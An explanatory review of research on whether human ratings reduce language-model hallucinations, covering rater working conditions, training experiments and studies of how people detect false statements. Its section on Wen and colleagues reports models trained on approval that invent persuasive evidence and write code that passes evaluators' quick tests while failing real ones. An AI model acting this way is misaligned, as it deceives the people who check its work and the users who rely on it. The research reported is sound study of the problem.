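Isolation can make this worse. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that GlobalLogic has forbidden content moderators working on Google products to ask each other too many questions while expecting them to be 97% accurate. Google told Fraizer that GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, is responsible for working conditions, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Moderation is a different job from fact-checking, but both depend on people interpreting guidelines the same way. Raters shouldn't discuss a claim before labelling it, but they need someone who can tell them how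 to interpret a word like "opened".

Some ratings attributed to people may be produced by AI. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter. Mercor, which hired two of the three, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. According to an internal document, AI detection tools are unreliable, so the people who review contractors' work look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast completion.

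This is a particular problem when a company uses human labels to test an automated judge. If a rater pastes the bridge claim into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the label may contain the same mistake the judge makes, and their agreement will look like human confirmation.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. One anonymous account can't show how common this is, and the contractor doubted that their ratings made much difference among those of hundreds of raters. A company would have trouble noticing this behaviour unless it had other people rate the same responses and compared the results.

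## Training experiments: what models learn from human ratings

When engineers fit a reward model, random ratings, like those of the contractor who spoke to Cox, mostly cancel out, but mistakes that many raters share do not, so training can pass them on to the language model.

Some experiments train models on feedback in which someone has identified or corrected false statements. Others train only on preference ratings. The term RLHF covers both, and some papers use it even when a language model made the labels. The results depend heavily on the kind of feedback and on who supplied it.

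### InstructGPT

The best-known early result comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, ranked the model's responses to train a reward model, and judged the finished models. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

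This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because GPT-3 had learned from neither the example answers nor the rankings. OpenAI also tested a version that learned only from the example answers, and it hallucinated less than the versions further trained with RLHF. The rankings may therefore have undone part of the improvement, possibly because OpenAI had told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness when ranking responses for training. The test measured faithfulness to a supplied text, so it provides little evidence about factual accuracy.

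### People who correct the errors

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had people correct a model's errors rather than rank its responses, because a ranking doesn't identify which statement was wrong. Annotators rewrote only the false parts of about 1,400 responses from Muffin, a model that answers questions about images and often describes things that aren't there. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

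Each original and its corrected version formed a pair for training with a variant of direct preference optimization, or DPO. This method needs no separate reward model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it calculates

m = log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a response and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, m is log 4, or about 1.39. Training then reduces the loss −log(1 / (1 + e^−βm)), where β is a constant, and the loss falls as m rises. This is the formula for fitting a reward model, with the change in the model's own probabilities in place of the score r. Yu and colleagues added a weight so that corrected words counted five times as much as unchanged ones.

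Human annotators then marked hallucinations in responses to 146 test items. The share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, the 34.8% relative reduction reported in the paper's abstract. The share with a hallucination of any type fell proportionally less, from 74.7% to 55.5%.

The corrections account for only about half of that fall, or 14 responses out of 146. Yu and colleagues had also trained the model on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images with human answers, and that training alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%. It did not lower the rate for objects, which was 34.3% afterward, so the whole improvement on objects came with the corrections. The study is small, but it has a useful control, and people rather than a model scored the results.

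Corrections also seem to use raters' time more efficiently than rankings. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on human rankings from another project instead, it took all 2,200 of them to reach roughly the hallucination rate achieved with 200 corrections. The rankings covered different responses, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result makes sense, because a correction changes only what was false, while a rater who prefers one long description to another may be reacting to any of many differences between them.

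Training on good answers can also make a model hallucinate more, though. Yu and colleagues also trained their model on 1,200 image descriptions by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that hallucinated less than theirs. Their model's overall hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They suggest that it learned to give as much detail as GPT-4V without being able to recognize as much in the images. An annotator who writes an ideal answer from scratch could cause the same problem by including facts the model hasn't learned. Editing the model's own response is less likely to cause it, because most of the response is unchanged.

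All these annotators could find an error by looking at the picture. Raters checking a factual claim, such as the opening date of a bridge, have to find a reliable source, so the experiment may be a poor guide to how well people would correct such claims.

### Automated labels for factual errors

Checking facts by hand is slow. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per model-written biography and labelled 505 of them for about $2,000. Tian and colleagues trained on 2,960 biographies, ten for each of 296 people. At the same rates, labelling these by hand would have taken about 440 hours and cost nearly $12,000.

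They used two automated methods instead. In the first, GPT-3.5 split each biography into separate claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia article. The biography's score was the share of claims that the article supported. The second method needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a language model answered it 20 times. The share of answers that agreed with the most common one estimated how likely the claim was to be true. For every pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score became the preferred response for DPO. They did the same with answers to medical questions.

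The comparison with an RLHF-trained model used Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences for general conversation. Averages per response, from the Wikipedia-based checker, were:

| Version of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Correct claims, biographies | Wrong claims, biographies | Share correct, biographies | Share correct, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 63.6% |
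| Fine-tuned on sample answers only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Then trained on Wikipedia-based labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| Then trained on the confidence estimates | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat, then trained on Wikipedia-based labels | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on Wikipedia-based labels had less than half Llama-2-Chat's error rate on biographies, but this isn't a fair comparison of automated and human labels. Tian and colleagues trained and tested their model on biographies and medical answers, while Meta had trained Llama-2-Chat for general conversation. The same checker also produced both the training labels and the test scores. Llama-2-Chat made more wrong claims per biography than the version fine-tuned only on sample answers because it made more claims overall, but a slightly higher share of its claims were correct, so the table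 doesn't show that preference ratings made Llama 2 less accurate.

The last row is a better test because it has the same starting point as the first. Further training with automated factual labels improved the accuracy of a model that had already been through RLHF, though by much less than the headline comparison suggests. After training on human preferences, the model evidently still had more to learn about avoiding false claims.

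Tian and colleagues also hired people to check that the improvement wasn't an artefact of the automated score. Compared with the fine-tuned starting model, Llama 1's human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical answers. The raters checked the answers against a named Wikipedia article. They didn't rate Llama-2-Chat, so their ratings support the claim that automated factual labels reduce errors but don't show that these labels work better than human ones.

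GPT-4 judged the models trained for factuality less conversational than the original models on most of the questions for which it compared their answers. A rater who values a friendly tone might have preferred the original, less accurate models.

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that RLHF reduced hallucinations in two small models, Alpaca and Vicuna. GPT-4 supplied the feedback, so the result is not evidence about human feedback. GPT-4 listed the errors in a model's response and rewrote the response until it found no more errors, up to five times. The original and the rewrite then became a pair for training the reward model. GPT-4 also scored the results from its own knowledge, without searching for evidence.

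The share of Alpaca's responses containing a hallucination fell from 65% to 55% on general questions and from 79% to 64% on education questions. On science questions it fell only from 48.0% to 47.0%, a difference of two responses, since each subject had about 200 test questions. The share of false claims in Alpaca's science answers rose slightly, from 13.2% to 13.8%.

In this study, people tested GPT-4 as a judge by labelling 1,000 ChatGPT responses. GPT-4's labels matched theirs more than 91% of the time in every subject. This is somewhat reassuring, though high agreement is easier to reach when most claims are true. Using GPT-4 to both train and evaluate the models is still a problem, because Alpaca and Vicuna could score better by learning to avoid only the errors that GPT-4 recognises.

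### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether a trained model's remaining errors become harder for people to notice, using two kinds of task. None of the studies above measured this.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had to choose an answer and argue for it. They trained this model in two ways, each using a different reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one learned from about 39,000 preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts.

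For programming, Wen and colleagues used APPS, a collection of problems with an average of 34 tests each. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated the judgements. In a pilot, people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem.

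They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 to judge the programs. The first group were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes to read the question, the passage and the argument and decide which answer was right. The second group were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had already used a trial to screen out careless applicants from both groups, including those who simply agreed with the model. Participants earned more for correct judgements. No one judged the same question twice or knew whether the output came from before or after RLHF.

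| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS, simulated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Anyone who judged the models by human approval would have seen progress that hadn't happened.

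Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a shift towards questions on which errors are harder to spot. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, and spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the programs from after training. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training, so the effect wasn't confined to a few people.

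Their comments suggest why. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through, which made its mistakes obvious. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more persuasive. In one case it invented a passage of economic statistics to support a wrong answer about scientific publishing, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Confident wording may also have helped persuade evaluators, since Hosking and colleagues had found that people tend to approve flawed answers when they are assertive.

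The programs changed in a similar way. They became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs passed those tests more often. For one problem, the program written before training passed 58% of the APPS tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The one written after training passed only 27% of the APPS tests but passed every test the evaluator tried.

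In these results, the raters' false acceptance rate f rose from 0.41 to 0.65 because the model changed, while the evaluators' skill and working conditions stayed the same. This complicates the theory of grading, which treated f as a given. Training on approval can therefore also weaken human review. If 20% of responses are wrong and a person checks every response, 8.2% of all responses get through with an error when f is 0.41, and about 13% do when f is 0.65. Users then receive over 50% more errors, even though the model's error rate hasn't risen.

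### How far the result extends

Evaluators had three minutes for a passage that would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. They had to rely heavily on the argument, so a persuasive one could mislead them more than it would someone who had read the text. Guessing between the two answers would be wrong half the time, so these evaluators had little independent ability to tell which was right. Their error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, but the study counted "not sure" as disagreement, which adds errors on correct answers. People with an hour and a search engine would probably have a lower false acceptance rate, and it might rise by less.

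But the time limit applied to the people who tested the models, not necessarily to those whose judgements trained them. The judgements behind the task-specific reward came from an earlier experiment without time limits, and training with that reward still made wrong answers more convincing. More time evidently doesn't prevent this when people judge how persuasive an argument is and a reward model is then trained on their mistakes.

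The programming result is weaker evidence about human ratings, because no person supplied the training reward. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests will probably learn to pass easy tests. The simulation was at least realistic, since it correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, nearly as strongly as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49). This supports the conclusion that training on what hurried reviewers check produces programs that get past them, but it doesn't establish how common this is when real ratings supply the reward.

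Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The experiment can't show whether larger models would improve more at the task itself, which would leave fewer wrong answers to defend, or would become better at defending them. The reward also stayed the same throughout training, whereas a company can collect new ratings as its model changes. New ratings would help if raters recognized that evidence was invented, but Wen and colleagues point out that developers who inspect outputs by hand can be deceived in the same way.

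Another experiment shows that the cause was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. Wen and colleagues trained the models again, rewarding only answers that matched the QuALITY key or programs that passed every APPS test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the original rewards. On QuALITY, the model's arguments stayed unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A team that chose between the models by approval might therefore have rejected the one with more correct answers.

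This better reward also came from people. Three to five people per question, with no time limit, supplied the correct answers on QuALITY, and people designed the APPS tests. The experiment gives a reason to distrust quick approval, but it also suggests that careful human judgement of whether an answer is right can be an excellent training signal. Such judgement is expensive, and in this experiment it didn't cover the supporting arguments, where much of the invented evidence appeared.

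Wen and colleagues measured how often people accept wrong answers, not how often models hallucinate. They give examples of fabricated evidence but don't count how often it appears before and after training. Their results show that hallucinations can become more convincing, but not that they become more frequent.

### Preference training with factual labels added

More recently, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) measured the hallucination rate itself. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, they compare ordinary DPO with F-DPO, a version that takes account of factual errors. They took their preference data from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 pairs in which both people and models had chosen the better response. GPT-4o-mini labeled each response as factual or hallucinated, and a language model created more false responses by inserting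 errors into correct ones. The final set contained 45,000 pairs.

F-DPO changes ordinary DPO in two ways. First, if the preferred response contains a hallucination and the rejected one doesn't, it swaps them. For example, if a rater preferred a fluent answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra", F-DPO would treat "Canberra" as the preferred response. Second, after any swaps, it replaces m in the DPO loss with m − λ for every pair in which only the preferred response is factual, where λ is a penalty. Ordinary DPO largely stops learning from a pair once m is well above zero. With λ set to 100, the model keeps learning from these pairs until m is close to 100. If both responses are factual or both contain hallucinations, F-DPO keeps the original preference and applies no penalty.

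They tried this on seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs from 0 to 10, and a response that scored below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table gives the share of such responses on examples held out from the training data and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts:

| Model | Held-out: before | After DPO | After F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | After DPO | After F-DPO |
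|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

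Ordinary preference training raised the hallucination rate of five models on the held-out examples and six on AlpacaEval. Some of these increases were tiny. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2-7B hallucinated in about three more responses out of 805, while Llama-3.2-1B did so in about 32 more. The direction of the change can also depend on the prompts, since Llama-3.2-1B hallucinated less on the held-out examples after the same training. Qwen3-8B also improved a good deal on those examples, without any factual labels. Preference training can raise or lower the hallucination rate, so it can't be relied on to reduce it.

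F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all the held-out comparisons, but its advantage over no further training is less consistent than the paper suggests. Gemma-2-2B hallucinated more on the held-out examples after F-DPO than before it, and three models hallucinated slightly more on AlpacaEval.

In the most informative test, Chaduvula and colleagues reversed the preference only in pairs where the preferred response was the less factual one, then trained five models with ordinary DPO, without the extra penalty. All five had lower hallucination rates than after DPO on the original pairs. Qwen2-7B's rate, for example, was 17.6% instead of 23.8%. This is good evidence that preferences for false answers caused some of the hallucinations. It doesn't show that human raters were responsible, because the Skywork preferences combine human and automated choices.

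The scoring is a further weakness. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the factual labels for training and judged the results, and its factuality scores sometimes reflected something other than truth. It gave one response 1 out of 10 for factuality because the response went along with a request to break an agency's encryption, which is a legal issue rather than a factual error. A model could therefore lower its measured hallucination rate by refusing harmful requests. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human ratings on a sample, which supports the scores but doesn't remove this problem.

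One result was scored with an answer key instead of by GPT-4o-mini. On 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B chose the correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. The drop after ordinary DPO is only 14 questions, but the improvement with F-DPO, which uses factual labels, is much larger.

All seven models had been trained for conversation before the experiment began. The "before" rates therefore reflect that earlier training, and the figures describe the effect of an extra round of preference training.

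### Fact-checkers as a source of reward

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. A long answer about history can't be checked this way, which gives developers a particular reason to want automated factual rewards for these models. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report that reasoning models hallucinated substantially more in long factual answers than comparable models without reasoning training.

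To fix this, they had an automated fact-checker score responses during reinforcement learning. Rewarding accuracy alone failed because the model learned to avoid errors by giving shorter or less relevant answers. They therefore rewarded detail and relevance as well as the share of claims that were supported. Across six benchmarks, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the answers became more detailed.

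Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A response earned 1 if an automated check against retrieved documents found no error, and 0 otherwise. This reduced hallucinations in long answers by about 39%. On short questions, the model also learned to say "I don't know" more often. The theory of grading predicts this, because an abstention contains no false claim for the checker to find.

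These experiments show that factual feedback can reduce hallucinations without a person rating each response. But a model trained against an automated checker could learn to produce errors that the checker misses, just as Wen and colleagues' model learned to produce errors that people miss. A test with the same kind of checker wouldn't reveal these errors, so human checks of the final outputs, like those Tian and colleagues ran, are valuable even if people supply none of the training labels.

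### Whether any study isolates the human contribution

Saying that human ratings reduce hallucinations could mean that they work better than no extra feedback, or that they work better than automated feedback. The available comparisons mostly address the first of these:

| Study | Who made the training labels | What the comparison was | Who scored the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Contractors, who wrote answers and ranked responses | GPT-3 without either kind of data | Contractors |
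| Yu and colleagues | People, who corrected false segments | The same model with and without the corrections | People, on 146 items |
| Tian and colleagues | Automated checkers | The fine-tuned starting model and Llama-2-Chat | An automated checker, with a smaller human check |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 | The same models before training | GPT-4 |
| Wen and colleagues | People for QuALITY, simple tests for APPS | The same models before training, and after training on true correctness | People, tested against reference labels |
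| Chaduvula and colleagues | People and models for preferences, GPT-4o-mini for facts | The same models before training and after ordinary DPO | GPT-4o-mini, plus an answer key for TruthfulQA |

Yu and colleagues come closest to isolating what people add, because their control had the same additional training except for the human corrections. But they didn't test whether a language model could have made the same corrections. Tian and colleagues compared Llama-2-Chat, which was trained on human labels of overall preference, with their own model, which was trained on automated labels of the accuracy of claims. The difference between the two models may come from what the labels measured rather than from who made them.

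A proper test would start from one model and one set of its responses. People with access to sources would mark the false claims, an automated checker would separately mark the same responses, and the team would train one copy of the model on each set of labels. A third copy would learn from ordinary preferences on the same responses, which would separate the effect of fact-checking from that of having a person involved. Experts who had supplied none of the labels would then check the copies' answers against evidence, without knowing which copy wrote each answer. The team would also test how often people accept each copy's remaining errors, since Wen and colleagues found that people can accept more errors even when accuracy stays the same.

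None of the studies above ran this test, although cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Human labels for a training set the size of Tian and colleagues' biography dataset would cost about $12,000 at the rates they cite.

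## Perception experiments: how well people spot false statements

Raters who label training data can only correct the errors they notice. They may miss a false statement because they don't know the fact, because they don't look it up, or because the wording persuades them. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a good reference book can make up for a rater's missing knowledge, but only if the rater consults it.

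Most perception experiments test ordinary readers, who quickly judge whether an answer seems true. Trained raters with guidelines, sources and enough time should do better, so these results are only a rough guide to what a well-run evaluation would miss. They may be a closer guide to what hurried commercial raters miss.

### How much factual errors count in an overall score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers assess 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, unfaithfulness to the prompt, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. These crowdworkers were closer to raters than to readers, because they had a written definition of each error. A separate group scored each text's overall quality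 from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how far each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and unfaithfulness had much smaller effects. Four kinds of error had no effect, but these were also the rarest, each occurring in fewer than 1% of texts.

Grading like this could encourage a model to guess, since raters penalized refusals more than factual errors. But a refusal isn't quite the same as saying "I don't know", and raters might penalize a model less if it explained what it was unsure about.

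There are at least two explanations for the small effect of factual errors. The people giving overall scores may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them but cared more about other things. Better checking would help only if they missed them. The regression may also understate the effect because it relied on the other group's error labels, and unreliable labels make any relationship look weaker than it is.

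The labels for factual errors were the least reliable of the ten. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. They call this good agreement, but AC1 corrects for chance differently from Cohen's kappa and is much higher when errors are rare. Two raters who each flag 5% of claims and agree on 94% of them have a kappa of 0.37 and an AC1 of 0.93. If the crowdworkers had flagged a fifth of the texts as factually wrong, an AC1 of 0.64 would mean that two of them agreed on about 76% of texts and had a kappa of about 0.24.

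The crowdworkers also had trouble judging facts separately from a response's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Participants rated it below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they marked these misplaced responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither rating should depend on the prompt and the instructions had told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general opinion of a response first and then find errors to match it. If so, their answers to a separate question about accuracy may still reflect that general opinion.

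### Confident wording

In their second study, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the text. They generated 1,500 outputs, some with hidden instructions to be assertive, cautious, complex or simple, and some without. Again, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another scored overall quality. A third group rated how assertive and how complex each output was, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

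The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cohere's Command 52B normally gave a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin. When told to be cautious, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the main results exclude refusals. Because the true number of errors could differ between tones, the researchers labelled 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared the crowdworkers' labels with their own.

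The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and less unfaithfulness than the researchers. The gap was wider for assertive responses and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers found more factual errors in the cautious responses than in responses written without any special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. (Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.) A team that used the crowdworkers' labels to choose between the cautious version of a model and the one without special instructions would therefore have picked the one with more factual errors.

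Complex language didn't have the same effect as confident language. The crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex responses as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

The paper acknowledges that the researchers' labels, which it calls "expert" in quotation marks, aren't strictly unbiased. The researchers had a hypothesis about assertiveness and could presumably tell from the text which responses were assertive. Comparing error rates rather than individual labels is also a problem. A crowdworker who flags true statements because they sound hesitant will report a higher error rate on cautious text, which narrows the gap with the researchers' rate without catching any more real errors. The result is good evidence that tone distorts the measured hallucination rate, but weaker evidence that people detect errors better in cautious text.

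Assertive responses also received higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation for complexity was 0.53. The direction of influence is unclear, because a response may seem assertive partly because it is good. But if raters reward confidence and also miss more errors in confident text, both effects would push a model trained on their ratings toward sounding confident.

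Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that this happens. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models, and Command 52B sounded less assertive. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that RLHF was the cause. The later experiments by Wen and colleagues are much better evidence about the effects of training on approval. Still, the Command 52B result shows that a model can get good ratings without sounding especially confident.

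### Planted falsehoods and a warning label

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured detection more directly by planting the errors. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA and had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each: a true one, which they checked by hand, one with a subtle fabrication (a minor hallucination), and one with an obvious fabrication (a major hallucination). When the question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the true answer was white, the minor hallucination was "a pale violet hue", and the major hallucination was a brilliant neon green that space agencies had supposedly kept secret.

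The participants were 419 US adults with no training in evaluation, recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each saw 18 question-and-answer pairs, six of each kind, and no one saw two answers to the same question. They could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

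| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Judged correctly, both groups | Liked, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | 72% | 71% |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | 29% | 52% |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | 53% | 34% |

Participants could tell the three kinds apart on average, but they were bad at rejecting individual falsehoods. They recognised fewer than a third of the minor hallucinations and liked more than half of them. Many people were probably unsure about the ones they missed rather than firmly convinced by them, because the average rating for minor hallucinations was close to the middle of the scale.

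The warning helped a little, raising the detection of minor hallucinations from 25% to 32% and of major ones from 48% to 57%. It didn't lower the ratings of true answers, as it might have if it had made people suspicious of everything. It increased dislikes of false answers but had no significant effect on how often people liked or shared them.

An improvement of this size would make little difference to human review. Suppose 20% of a model's responses contain a minor falsehood, and a person checks every response and lets through any they don't recognise as false. At these detection rates, errors would go out in 14.9% of responses without the warning and 13.6% with it.

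The conditions weren't good for finding errors. Nahar and colleagues didn't ask participants to look anything up, and half finished within 16 minutes, which is less than a minute per answer even if the other questions took no time. The researchers recommend training participants extensively in future studies, but they didn't compare trained and untrained people, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

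However, the planted errors may have been easier to spot than real ones. The model had instructions to fabricate, and this showed in its style. The answer that called the sun violet used the word "surprisingly", and the one that called it neon green mentioned secrets and revelations. A reader who knew nothing about the sun could distrust these answers because they sounded like tabloid stories. A model that gets a date wrong by mistake usually states it in the same tone as a correct date. Readers may also have been reacting to the sensational style when they gave likes, so the likes are weak support for the researchers' suggestion that learning from users' reactions could reduce hallucinations.

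### Friendly and conversational chatbots

A chatbot's conversational style, like its confidence, can affect whether people believe it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a prompt from a list, and a chatbot that was either highly conversational or less so replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy at treating cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational, even when the claim was blatantly wrong.

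This helps separate the effect of style from lack of knowledge. Most adults presumably know enough to doubt the claim about ginger, so a more conversational reply seems to have made them less inclined to use what they knew. More information about cancer might not have helped them much.

Warmth can have a similar effect when the facts are obscure. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot gave each participant three correct answers and three wrong ones. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's. The researchers think warmth works indirectly, by influencing people who are already uncertain.

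A pleasant manner doesn't always make people more gullible, however. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, found that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's hallucinations when it was polite. Politeness isn't the same as warmth. A polite chatbot might ask before it offers advice, for example, which could give the user a moment to think, while a warm one might simply be encouraging. None of these experiments shows that a company could fix the problem by making its chatbot curt.

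Models differ in style as well as accuracy, which makes it harder for a team to measure hallucinations with human raters. If a new model is friendlier than the old one, raters may report fewer errors even if it makes just as many.

### Who checks, and whether checking works

Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm, describes a review co-written by one of its staff that separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. A person can doubt an answer without looking it up, or look it up and still rely on the wrong answer. A warning label mainly affects whether people doubt an answer, and a search engine helps only those who use it to check.

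Yazan and colleagues let participants use any other source and used a browser extension to record the pages they visited. Earlier studies had usually relied on people's reports of whether they had checked. Some participants checked every answer, often because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Others never saw a need to check. Whether participants checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on anything about the answer. The false answers therefore didn't get much more scrutiny than the true ones.

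One question was which country has the most forested area per capita, and the chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana. Someone who knew that French Guiana is part of France could have rejected this without searching. Another was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and the chatbot said 2000 instead of 2009. Hardly anyone would know that date from memory, and the wrong one doesn't look suspicious, so a person who only checks answers that seem odd would probably accept it.

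Reference labels can also go out of date. The correct answer to the forest question was Suriname during the experiment, but by the time the paper appeared, a newer source ranked Guyana first. A rater who looked it up later could mark a label that was correct during the experiment as an error.

Participants received £0.10 for each question they answered, apparently whether or not they got it right, so they had little reason to spend time checking. Commercial raters who lose pay when they exceed a time limit may have even less reason to check. People who check everything, whatever they think of the answer, would be well suited to rating, even though this habit wastes an ordinary user's time.

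Checking answers with another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but checking them with ordinary web search didn't. This doesn't prove that a second chatbot is a better fact-checker, because participants chose their own sources, and those who consulted another chatbot may have differed in other ways. The experiment also favoured a second chatbot because the researchers had assigned the wrong answers, and another model probably had no particular tendency to repeat them. When a model makes its own mistake, a second model trained on similar text may well make the same one.

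Other experiments on searching have had mixed results. Yazan and colleagues cite a medical question-answering study by Kim and colleagues in which people could consult sources besides the chatbot. Those who searched the web agreed less blindly with the chatbot and were more accurate. But people with access to the chatbot checked less and were less accurate overall than people without it. So providing a search engine didn't fully make up for the effect of seeing the chatbot's answer first. This is another reason to hide an automated judge's verdict from raters.

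In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues also cite, however, searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. People with low digital literacy were especially likely to find unreliable results. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because established medical facts are easy to find in good sources, whereas a search for a false news story may lead to other sites that repeat it.

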